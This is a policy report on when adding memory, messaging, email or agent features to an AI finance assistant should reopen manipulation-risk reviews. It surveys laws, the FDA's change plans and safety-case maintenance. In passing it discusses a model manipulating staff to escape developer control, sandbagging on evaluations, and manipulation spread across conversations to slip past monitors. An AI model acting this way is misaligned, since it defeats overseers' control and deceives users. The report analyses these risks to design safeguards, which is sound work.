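Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, and the duties for those systems do not yet apply. A substantial modification is a change made after release that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The high-risk list includes systems that judge people's creditworthiness and systems intended to influence elections. An assistant that helps Ruth budget would usually fall outside it.

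The Act's ban on harmful manipulation applies much more widely. Since 2 February 2025, nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. These bans would apply to Ruth's assistant with or without memory, but they don't require a review when a product changes. A company that adds memory doesn't have to check whether the feature makes manipulation more likely, although the company would be liable if the product broke a ban.

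If the company rents its model from a large developer, it also does not have most of the duties that apply to the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Adding memory requires no training, so it falls below that threshold. The large developer would still have to consider such products under the code if it had reason to believe they had changed the risk.

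### American laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version as closely tracking California's law in many respects.

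California's and New York's laws both require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The developer largely decides what "substantially modified" means. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a large developer's published framework must cover how it determines that a model has changed enough to require disclosure. A developer could count adding an email tool as a substantial modification, but the phrase more naturally refers to a model with new weights.

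The laws also apply to few companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, so the company behind Ruth's assistant would be exempt if it rented its model from another developer.

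Both laws address catastrophic risk and do not treat manipulation as a risk in its own right. In California, catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or doing something without meaningful human oversight that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The listed crimes include extortion and theft by false pretences.

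A model that defrauded people on its own could therefore qualify, but only if the fraud were huge. At $100,000 per victim, one incident would have to involve more than 10,000 people. A swindler who uses the model to write letters to Ruth would not meet the autonomous crime condition, because he directs the model. The laws come closer to covering the scenario described by Dassanayake and colleagues, in which a model manipulates an employee to escape its developer's control, but the harm would still have to reach the same scale.

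Davis Polk notes that New York's definition excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A model's developer might rely on this exclusion if the manipulation came mostly from an outside firm's memory and messaging software.

### Laws that already attach duties to features

Britain's Online Safety Act (2023) requires a service to do another risk assessment before it makes "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation". The requirement isn't specific to AI, so adding memory or outbound messaging could qualify as easily as replacing the model. But the Act as passed covers search engines and services on which users encounter content from other users, and the assessments concern illegal content and harm to children. For example, a social network that gave its users an AI companion might have to assess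 the change for fraud risk. A private chat between one user and an assistant would generally fall outside the Act unless the assistant also worked as a search engine.

The EU's Digital Services Act, fully in force since 17 February 2024, has a similar rule in Article 34. Very large platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess their systemic risks every year and before launching "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact on the risks identified". The risks include effects on elections, consumer protection and mental well-being, so manipulation can fall within them. The threshold is high, and the company first judges whether a feature meets it. If a platform of that size added an assistant that messaged all its users about their finances, it would be hard to argue that the change was minor.

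China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, which concern AI that interacts with people in a human-like way, come closest in subject matter. According to Digital Policy Alert, the authorities adopted them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* says concerns about such services include emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, particularly among minors and older adults. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, reports that providers are liable for breaches.

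Under China's draft measures, companies would have had to carry out a security assessment when they launched or materially changed human-like functions, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. Mayer Brown (2026), writing before the final text appeared, also lists as a trigger new technologies likely to cause major changes to the service. The draft would also have barred providers from obstructing users who wanted to leave, which would have ruled out at least the most forceful of the replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues studied.

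It is less clear what the final measures require. Latham & Watkins says companies must assess a service before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, but doesn't mention added functions. If that summary is complete, a company could add memory to an existing companion without a new assessment, unless the change pushed the service past one of those user thresholds. The measures might not apply to Ruth's assistant, because it gives financial help and doesn't offer emotional companionship.

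The table compares the rules for a company that adds the three features and leaves the weights unchanged.

| Rule | What triggers a review | Would memory, outbound messaging or an email tool reopen the question of manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework | A model version with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance | Probably not |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Changes that affect its tracked risks, which exclude persuasion | No |
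| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | For models under the EU Act, use or integrations that materially increase risk | Possibly, but it has no manipulation tier to check |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A significantly more capable public model, or a riskier internal one | No |
| EU code of practice | A material change in affordances, use or integrations | Email tool probably; the other two if the change is material |
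| EU AI Act, substantial modification | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Only in a high-risk system, once those duties apply |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | None, because the ban applies at all times | No, but harmful manipulation is illegal |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Probably not |
| UK Online Safety Act | A significant change in design or operation | Possibly, for search engines and services that share users' content |
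| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | A function likely to have a critical impact, and every year | Possibly, for very large platforms and search engines |
| China's 2026 measures | Launch of a human-like service, or reaching a user threshold | Unclear for functions added later |

### The case against reviewing every feature

Companies change their chat assistants constantly, and reviewing each change would be expensive. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A year has about 250 business days, so a company that reviewed one change at a time could make about twelve changes a year. If each review used the 4,603 people needed to meet the example standard of Dassanayake and colleagues, twelve reviews would take about 55,000 participants, which only the largest developers could afford.

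Delaying a feature can also hurt customers. An assistant that remembers Ruth's instruction never to suggest risky funds is safer than one that forgets it after every conversation. If something goes wrong, a company can switch a feature off within hours. On this argument, companies should launch features quickly, watch what happens and reverse their mistakes.

Rules that trigger expensive safeguards or delays can also distort a company's judgement. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports a concern that Anthropic's earlier policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because doing so would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This could have given a misleading picture of the risk. A company that had to stop a launch whenever a feature was "material" would have the same incentive to judge its features immaterial. It could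 also divide a large change into small ones. For example, it could let the assistant remember Ruth's name in March, her savings in April and her bereavement in May, and call each change minor.

A trigger need not lead to a full new study, which limits the cost. Under the EU code, a company does not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. It must run lighter evaluations, which don't have to meet the standards for a full one, at points it chooses in advance. It can define those points by changes in affordances as well as by time or computing power. The company could start with the small trial described earlier, with about 450 people in each group, and commission a larger study only if the trial found an effect. OpenAI has a similar step, but its examples of when to use it are an updated model or reason to believe that a model's risk profile has changed, not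 a new feature.

Even a light evaluation of a memory feature would be slow, because the company cannot observe three months of contact in 20 business days. The company could release the feature to a small group first and expand access as results came in, which is one of the code's examples of safety measures. This would put fewer people at risk while the company gathers evidence, though those people would bear the risk that the test is meant to measure.

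The argument that a product change can be reversed is stronger for a faulty email tool than for slow influence. If the assistant sent strangers misleading emails, complaints would probably arrive within days. If it gradually won Ruth's trust and then steered her into a bad fund, the company might not learn of it for months, and switching off memory would not return her money.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies have an incentive to avoid reassessment. A rule triggered by an observable event, such as connecting an email tool, is harder to evade than one that depends on whether a change is material, but it will also catch harmless changes, such as a weekly summary that Ruth requested. Comparing each release with the last configuration the company assessed, rather than with the previous release, would show when small changes have added up. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)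 already has medical device makers compare a changed device with the version it last cleared.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

The FDA also has a way to avoid reviewing every change. Makers of medical devices that use AI want to retrain and adjust their software after release, and a fresh application each time would make this impractical. Since December 2022, federal law has let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

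- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, including the results it must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

Suppose a maker sells software that detects heart disease from scans and expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner. The maker could get advance approval for a plan to retrain the software on the new images, then release the update without another application if accuracy stayed above a stated level. If accuracy fell below that level, the plan would not cover the release. The plan also would not allow the maker to adapt the software to detect lung cancer, because changes must stay within the device's intended use.

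A plan of this kind for Ruth's assistant could list memory and outbound messaging as planned changes before the first release, with a test and a pass mark for each. Reviewers would then do most of their work once, which would answer much of the objection about cost. The company would also have less incentive to call a change immaterial, because it would already have agreed which changes were covered and how to test them.

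The comparison with medicine is limited in two ways. The maker of the heart software can check its results against diagnoses that doctors have confirmed, but researchers have no agreed test for how much influence memory adds over three months. A plan covering manipulation would need such a test for its protocol to be of much use. The FDA can also reject a vague plan, whereas under the EU code a developer reports to the European AI Office but decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

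Under the EU's AI Act, a change that a provider planned for in its initial assessment does not count as a substantial modification. The code requires a developer to state in its report the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer has grounds to update the report. A developer could include the addition of memory, outbound messaging or email access among these conditions, but the code does not specifically require it.

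## A worked example of a scoped claim and four product changes

A company can agree in advance how to handle a product change only if its original claim makes clear what it covers. Suppose Ruth's company trained the model behind her finance assistant and offers it only inside its own app. On 1 March, the company launches the assistant and announces that "the model cannot manipulate users". The company, its trials and their results are invented, but the method for writing and maintaining the claim comes from published work on safety cases.

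The announcement omits the configuration, the harm, the threshold, the people and the period of contact. If the company adds memory in June, its managers could reasonably disagree about whether the claim still holds.

### From a loose claim to a scoped one

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model lacks the ability to create unacceptable risks of cyberattack. The developer starts with an objective and lists risk models, each of which names an attacker, a method and a target. It then tests the model on proxy tasks and justifies each step, for example by showing that a model that fails the tasks would also fail at the attack. Finally, it lists the defeaters that could overturn the argument.

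The objective for Ruth's assistant is that it does not talk customers into ruinous investments. One risk model is an employee who edits the system prompt and uses the assistant to push a bad fund. Another is a misaligned model that pursues a similar aim on its own. For the proxy task, the company gives each volunteer a practice account with £50 that they can keep. The assistant tries to talk them into revealing the account's password, which the researchers have told them never to share.

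The scoped claim is that, from 1 March to 31 August, the assistant could talk fewer than 2% of customers into a ruinous investment over 90 days of daily use, even if it or the person writing its instructions tried. The company attaches these terms:

- Input: the model receives only its system prompt, the current conversation and public fund prices.
- Start: the model runs only when a customer sends a message.
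- Output: the model's replies appear only on that customer's screen.
- Permissions: the assistant has no account of its own and can do nothing except reply and look up fund prices.
- People: the customers are adults in the United Kingdom who opened their own accounts.
- Contact: a customer talks to the assistant for up to an hour a day for 90 days.
- Harm: a customer puts more than a quarter of their savings into an investment that an independent adviser would call unsuitable, and would not have done so without the assistant.
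- Confidence: the company is 99% confident that the rate is below 2%.
- Defeat: the claim lapses early if the weights change, if any of the first four terms stops being true, if a fourth person gives up the password in the 90-day trial, or if someone finds a way of prompting the model that more than doubles its success.

The 2% limit applies to customers whom someone is trying to manipulate, so the expected rate of harm among all customers is lower. Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical limit on overall risk because they think that nobody can yet evaluate one reliably and that a number would suggest more rigour than exists. The company can measure its figure, which is a success rate in a test, but readers could easily mistake it for a forecast of harm. Choosing 2% over 1% or 5% is also a value judgement that no test can settle.

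The first four terms list everything the product may do. If the Input term only ruled out memory, the company could connect the assistant to Ruth's bank statements without violating the term, and the assistant could see that a life insurance payment had arrived. Because the list is complete, any new source of information counts as a change.

Safety engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines a symbol called "context" that limits the scope of a claim and of all the smaller claims and evidence that support it. If the company attaches its first six terms as context, a reader of any test result can see the conditions under which it holds. The standard also uses a hollow diamond to mark a claim that the author has deliberately left unsupported.

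Graydon (2014) warns in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* that people can read such a statement in several ways. A description of the product might mean that the product in use matches it, or only that the argument is about a product of that kind. On the second reading, if an engineer switched memory on by mistake, the safety case would still contain no false statement, but it would no longer describe Ruth's assistant. The company therefore needs a separate claim that the live product matches its terms. Graydon discusses a safety argument for an insulin pump that handles this problem well. The argument relies on the pump's design documents, so it also includes claims that patients rarely tamper with their pumps and that the pump's own checks would probably reveal tampering.

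### The evidence for each part

The company ran two studies before launch. It used a version of the model without safety training and gave it the most persuasive instructions its staff could find. In the first study, 4,603 volunteers had one conversation each, much as in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. In the second, 500 volunteers talked to the assistant every day for 90 days. Nobody in either study revealed the password.

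| Part of the claim | Evidence | Quality of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one conversation | 4,603 volunteers, so the rate is below 0.1% | Good for the password task |
| Effect of 90 days of contact | 500 volunteers, so the rate is below 0.92% | Uncertain, because the method is new |
| Password task stands in for a ruinous investment | Expert opinion | No good test exists |
| Volunteers represent customers | Similar ages and savings | No good test exists for recently bereaved people |
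| Model showed its full ability | No safety training, strong instructions, and noise added to the weights | No test rules out deliberate underperformance |
| Live product matches the terms | Automatic daily check of the settings | Good |

The password task is easy to score. Goemans and colleagues recommend "capture the flag" exercises for cyberattacks for the same reason. The attacker either finds a hidden piece of text or does not. But finding a flag requires some of the same skills as a real attack, whereas Ruth might guard her password carefully and still trust the assistant's advice about a fund. Goemans and colleagues also note that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks at which the system does badly, and the company could have a similar motive for testing with a password instead of an investment.

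The gap for bereaved customers is more serious. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest risk models, because a system that cannot carry out the simplest attacks is unlikely to manage harder ones. The easiest person to manipulate is probably someone in distress, but researchers could not ethically try to manipulate such a person. If one customer in a hundred is recently bereaved, the 90-day trial would include about five such people. If none of them were harmed, the company could conclude only that the rate of harm among recently bereaved customers is below about 60%. Ruth is a widow, so the evidence is weakest for someone like her. The company might therefore delay large transfers by three days from the start.

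The two studies are also less independent than they look, because both rely on the password task. If that task is a poor stand-in for harm, both studies lose most of their value.

### Running the changes through the claim

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, divide the response to a change into a damage phase and a recovery phase. In the damage phase, an engineer marks the statement that the change contradicts and follows the links to everything that depends on it. All of it is treated as suspect until the engineer clears the parts that the change does not affect. In the recovery phase, the engineer considers whether to relax the requirement, narrow the context or find more evidence. A repair can cause damage elsewhere, so it has to go through the same process.

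One of Kelly and McDermid's examples is a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, which has to respond within five seconds. An analysis of the code puts the slowest response at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest measured in tests is 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The slowest test result is still 2.6 seconds under the limit, so the engineers can redo the analysis without abandoning the claim. Kelly and McDermid compare such a margin to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs damage before it reaches the parts that matter. The company's margin is twentyfold for one conversation but only about twofold for 90 days.

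The table shows the result of making each change separately to the March product, with the same weights.

| Change | Terms that break | Evidence that survives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on by default | Input | One-conversation study, for new customers | Limited retest |
| Weekly messages from a fixed template | Start | All of it | No action beyond a recorded decision |
| Weekly messages that the model writes and times | Start and Input | One-conversation study, for chats that customers start | Limited retest |
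| Email to third parties | Output, Permissions and People | Both studies, but only for customers | New case |
| Long-running agent with its own account | All four product terms, People and Contact | One-conversation study, as background | Move to safeguards |

#### Memory on by default

The Input term is context for the main claim, so at first everything below the claim is in doubt. The company can show that much of it still holds. A new customer's memory is empty on the first day, so the one-conversation study still applies to that day. Adding noise to the weights tested the model itself, and the choice of volunteers has nothing to do with memory. But the 500 volunteers in the long trial used an assistant without memory, and a twofold margin is too small to cover an effect that nobody has measured.

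The company therefore repeats the 90-day trial with memory on and leaves the feature off for customers in the meantime. A shorter trial could mislead, as the early sessions did in simulations by Kaneko and colleagues. With 500 volunteers, the company can still be 99% confident that the rate is below 2% if up to three give up the password, but not if four do.

If Ruth were already a customer and the company built memories from her stored chats, the assistant's input could include her husband's death the first time she used the new feature. The one-conversation study would then not apply to her at all. The company can avoid this by starting everyone with an empty memory.

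#### Weekly messages

Suppose software fills in a template with Ruth's spending and sends it every Friday at six. The model controls neither the words nor the timing. A customer who had stopped using the app would receive at most 13 messages in 90 days, whereas the company paid volunteers in its long trial to talk to the assistant every day. The trial therefore already covers more contact than the messages add, and the company can amend the Start term without changing its tests.

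Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reasons for such "no-impact" decisions. If a product manager later wants the model to write the Friday message, the record will show that the earlier decision depended on the template.

Letting the model choose when to send the messages it writes would require more than a note in the record. To choose well, the model would need information about Ruth's day, which breaks the Input term. It could also wait for an evening when she has lost money. In the earlier illustration, that raised the chance of harm almost fiftyfold, far more than a twofold margin allows for. The retest would also have to include evenings when participants have lost money, so the researchers would have to let the balance of the practice account rise and fall.

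#### Email to third parties

Ruth's daughter never opened an account, so the claim does not cover her. The company's studies are still evidence about conversations with customers, but not about how someone reacts to an email sent on her mother's behalf. The harm may also differ, since the daughter might lend money or disclose something private.

The company therefore needs a new case with its own risk models and tasks, and limits on both the total number of people harmed and the share of customers harmed. It could try to show that the AI cannot manipulate people in a trial with consenting volunteers, or it could require Ruth to approve each message.

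Over time, customers may start approving emails without reading them. Kelly and McDermid describe a warning buzzer on British trains that drivers might learn to cancel by habit if it sounds too often. A safety case that assumes drivers respond to the buzzer would then fail, although nobody had changed the train. The company could check whether customers still read the emails by putting harmless mistakes, such as the wrong day of the week, into some drafts and counting how many customers notice.

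#### A long-running agent with its own account

Now suppose the company offers an agent that works for weeks at a time and uses its own account to deal with banks and insurers for Ruth. The agent could keep files, sign up for services and ask people for further permissions. The company could no longer list the configurations its claim covers, because the agent could create new ones.

None of the ways to recover the claim works well. Relaxing the 2% limit would mean accepting more harm. Narrowing the context enough to restore the old terms would turn the agent back into a chat assistant. More evidence would have to cover configurations that nobody has foreseen. The company therefore has to stop arguing that the AI is unable to manipulate people and argue instead that its safeguards are strong enough.

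Dassanayake and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard against manipulation by an AI that a company uses internally. Detection means monitoring conversations for signs of manipulation, disruption means controlling how information passes between the AI and people, and fortification means strengthening human and technical defences. For Ruth's agent, the company could check outgoing messages, hold back any that ask for money, and require a second person to confirm payments. If every unchecked attempt succeeded, these safeguards would have to stop more than 98% of attempts. Dassanayake and colleagues also warn that an attack spread over many conversations can escape a monitor that looks for single suspicious events, so the company would have to review all of the agent's conversations with each person together.

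This repair creates a new risk. To monitor the agent, staff need access to Ruth's correspondence, which would give a dishonest employee, the attacker in the company's first risk model, a detailed file on her. The company would have to limit who can read the records and log each time someone does.

### The trade-off between narrow and broad claims

The company could have limited its first claim to a single conversation. That claim would have been much easier to prove, needing only 228 volunteers to show a rate below 2%, but it would have stopped covering Ruth on her second day. The March claim will stop covering her on day 91, even if the company never changes the product. The company can prepare by keeping its 500 volunteers in the trial after launch. They started three months before the first customers, so the company will always have evidence about longer contact than any customer has had.

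At the other extreme, the company could claim that no product built on these weights could manipulate anyone. It would then need evidence about strangers, agents and years of contact, but it has no good test even for bereaved customers in a simple chat.

A claim of medium breadth is more practical. Before launch, the company could test the assistant with memory only, with model-written messages only, with both and with neither, since customers may switch one feature off. That would take 2,000 volunteers for 90 days. Testing each feature as it is added would eventually take as many people, and would delay each new feature by three months. Testing everything before launch avoids those delays, though the company may pay to test a feature it never launches.

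The trials used the most persuasive instructions the staff could find, so the company can reword its ordinary system prompt every week without a new test, unless someone finds much stronger instructions.

The method can still flag too much. If the company added exchange rates to the model's input, the change would break the Input term, and someone would have to record why this hardly matters. The literature review *Safety Case Maintenance* found that existing approaches flag more of a safety case than a change actually affects, and that companies still do this work by hand, which is expensive and prone to error.

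It can also miss changes. A button that copies the assistant's reply into an email breaks no term, because the reply still appears only on Ruth's screen and Ruth sends the message herself. But the button makes it easier for the model's words to reach her daughter. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, point out that changes in a system's surroundings can also invalidate evidence. If a market crash left thousands of customers frightened about their savings, the volunteers from a calm winter might no longer represent them, even though the product had not changed.

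### Who has to tell whom

The terms are useful only if the people who notice a change tell those who can act on it. Feakins and colleagues describe two arrangements from established safety industries. One is a hazard log, which records each danger and can assign someone to deal with it. The other is a named risk owner, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. Ruth's company also needs an editor to keep the safety case up to date.

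| Event | Who notices | Whom they tell | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone proposes a new feature | Product manager | Editor, before design starts | The editor lists the broken terms and proposes a response |
| The live settings differ from the terms | Release engineer | Editor and risk owner, the same day | The engineer restores the old settings |
| Someone finds stronger instructions for the model | Research staff | Editor | The research staff repeat part of the trials |
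| A fourth volunteer gives up the password | Trial team | Risk owner, the same day | The claim lapses and the emergency plan begins |
| Customers complain or approve emails without reading them | Support staff and data analysts | Editor | The editor reviews the assumptions about customers |
| The claim is a month from expiry | Editor | Risk owner | The company renews the claim or prepares to withdraw the product |

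The first notification is the easiest to miss. Kelly and McDermid found that engineers struggle to recognise which changes matter, because a minor change that seems harmless can undermine the argument. A product manager may regard memory as a convenience and never think of manipulation. The company can rely less on her judgement if its release software blocks every new feature until the editor records a decision. The decision can be one line for a new colour scheme. But if the editor approves everything in one line, the safety case becomes what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a formality that justifies whatever the company was going to do.

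Information also has to come back from customers. Kelly and McDermid cite a British defence standard that requires contractors to run a documented system for reporting, investigating and correcting any incident that may affect safety. At Ruth's company, support staff would need to know that a complaint about a bad investment might be evidence against the safety case. Otherwise they might refund the customer and close the file without reporting the complaint.

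Goemans and colleagues recommend two written plans for when monitoring reveals a new risk: a revision protocol for updating the safety case and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline quickly. They warn that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down, so the company should agree before launch that the risk owner can switch a feature off without the consent of the person responsible for its revenue. The risk owner also decides when the company must inform its regulators or an outside reviewer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers obtain a justification for how long a case remains valid. The company could supply this justification from the trial group's results.
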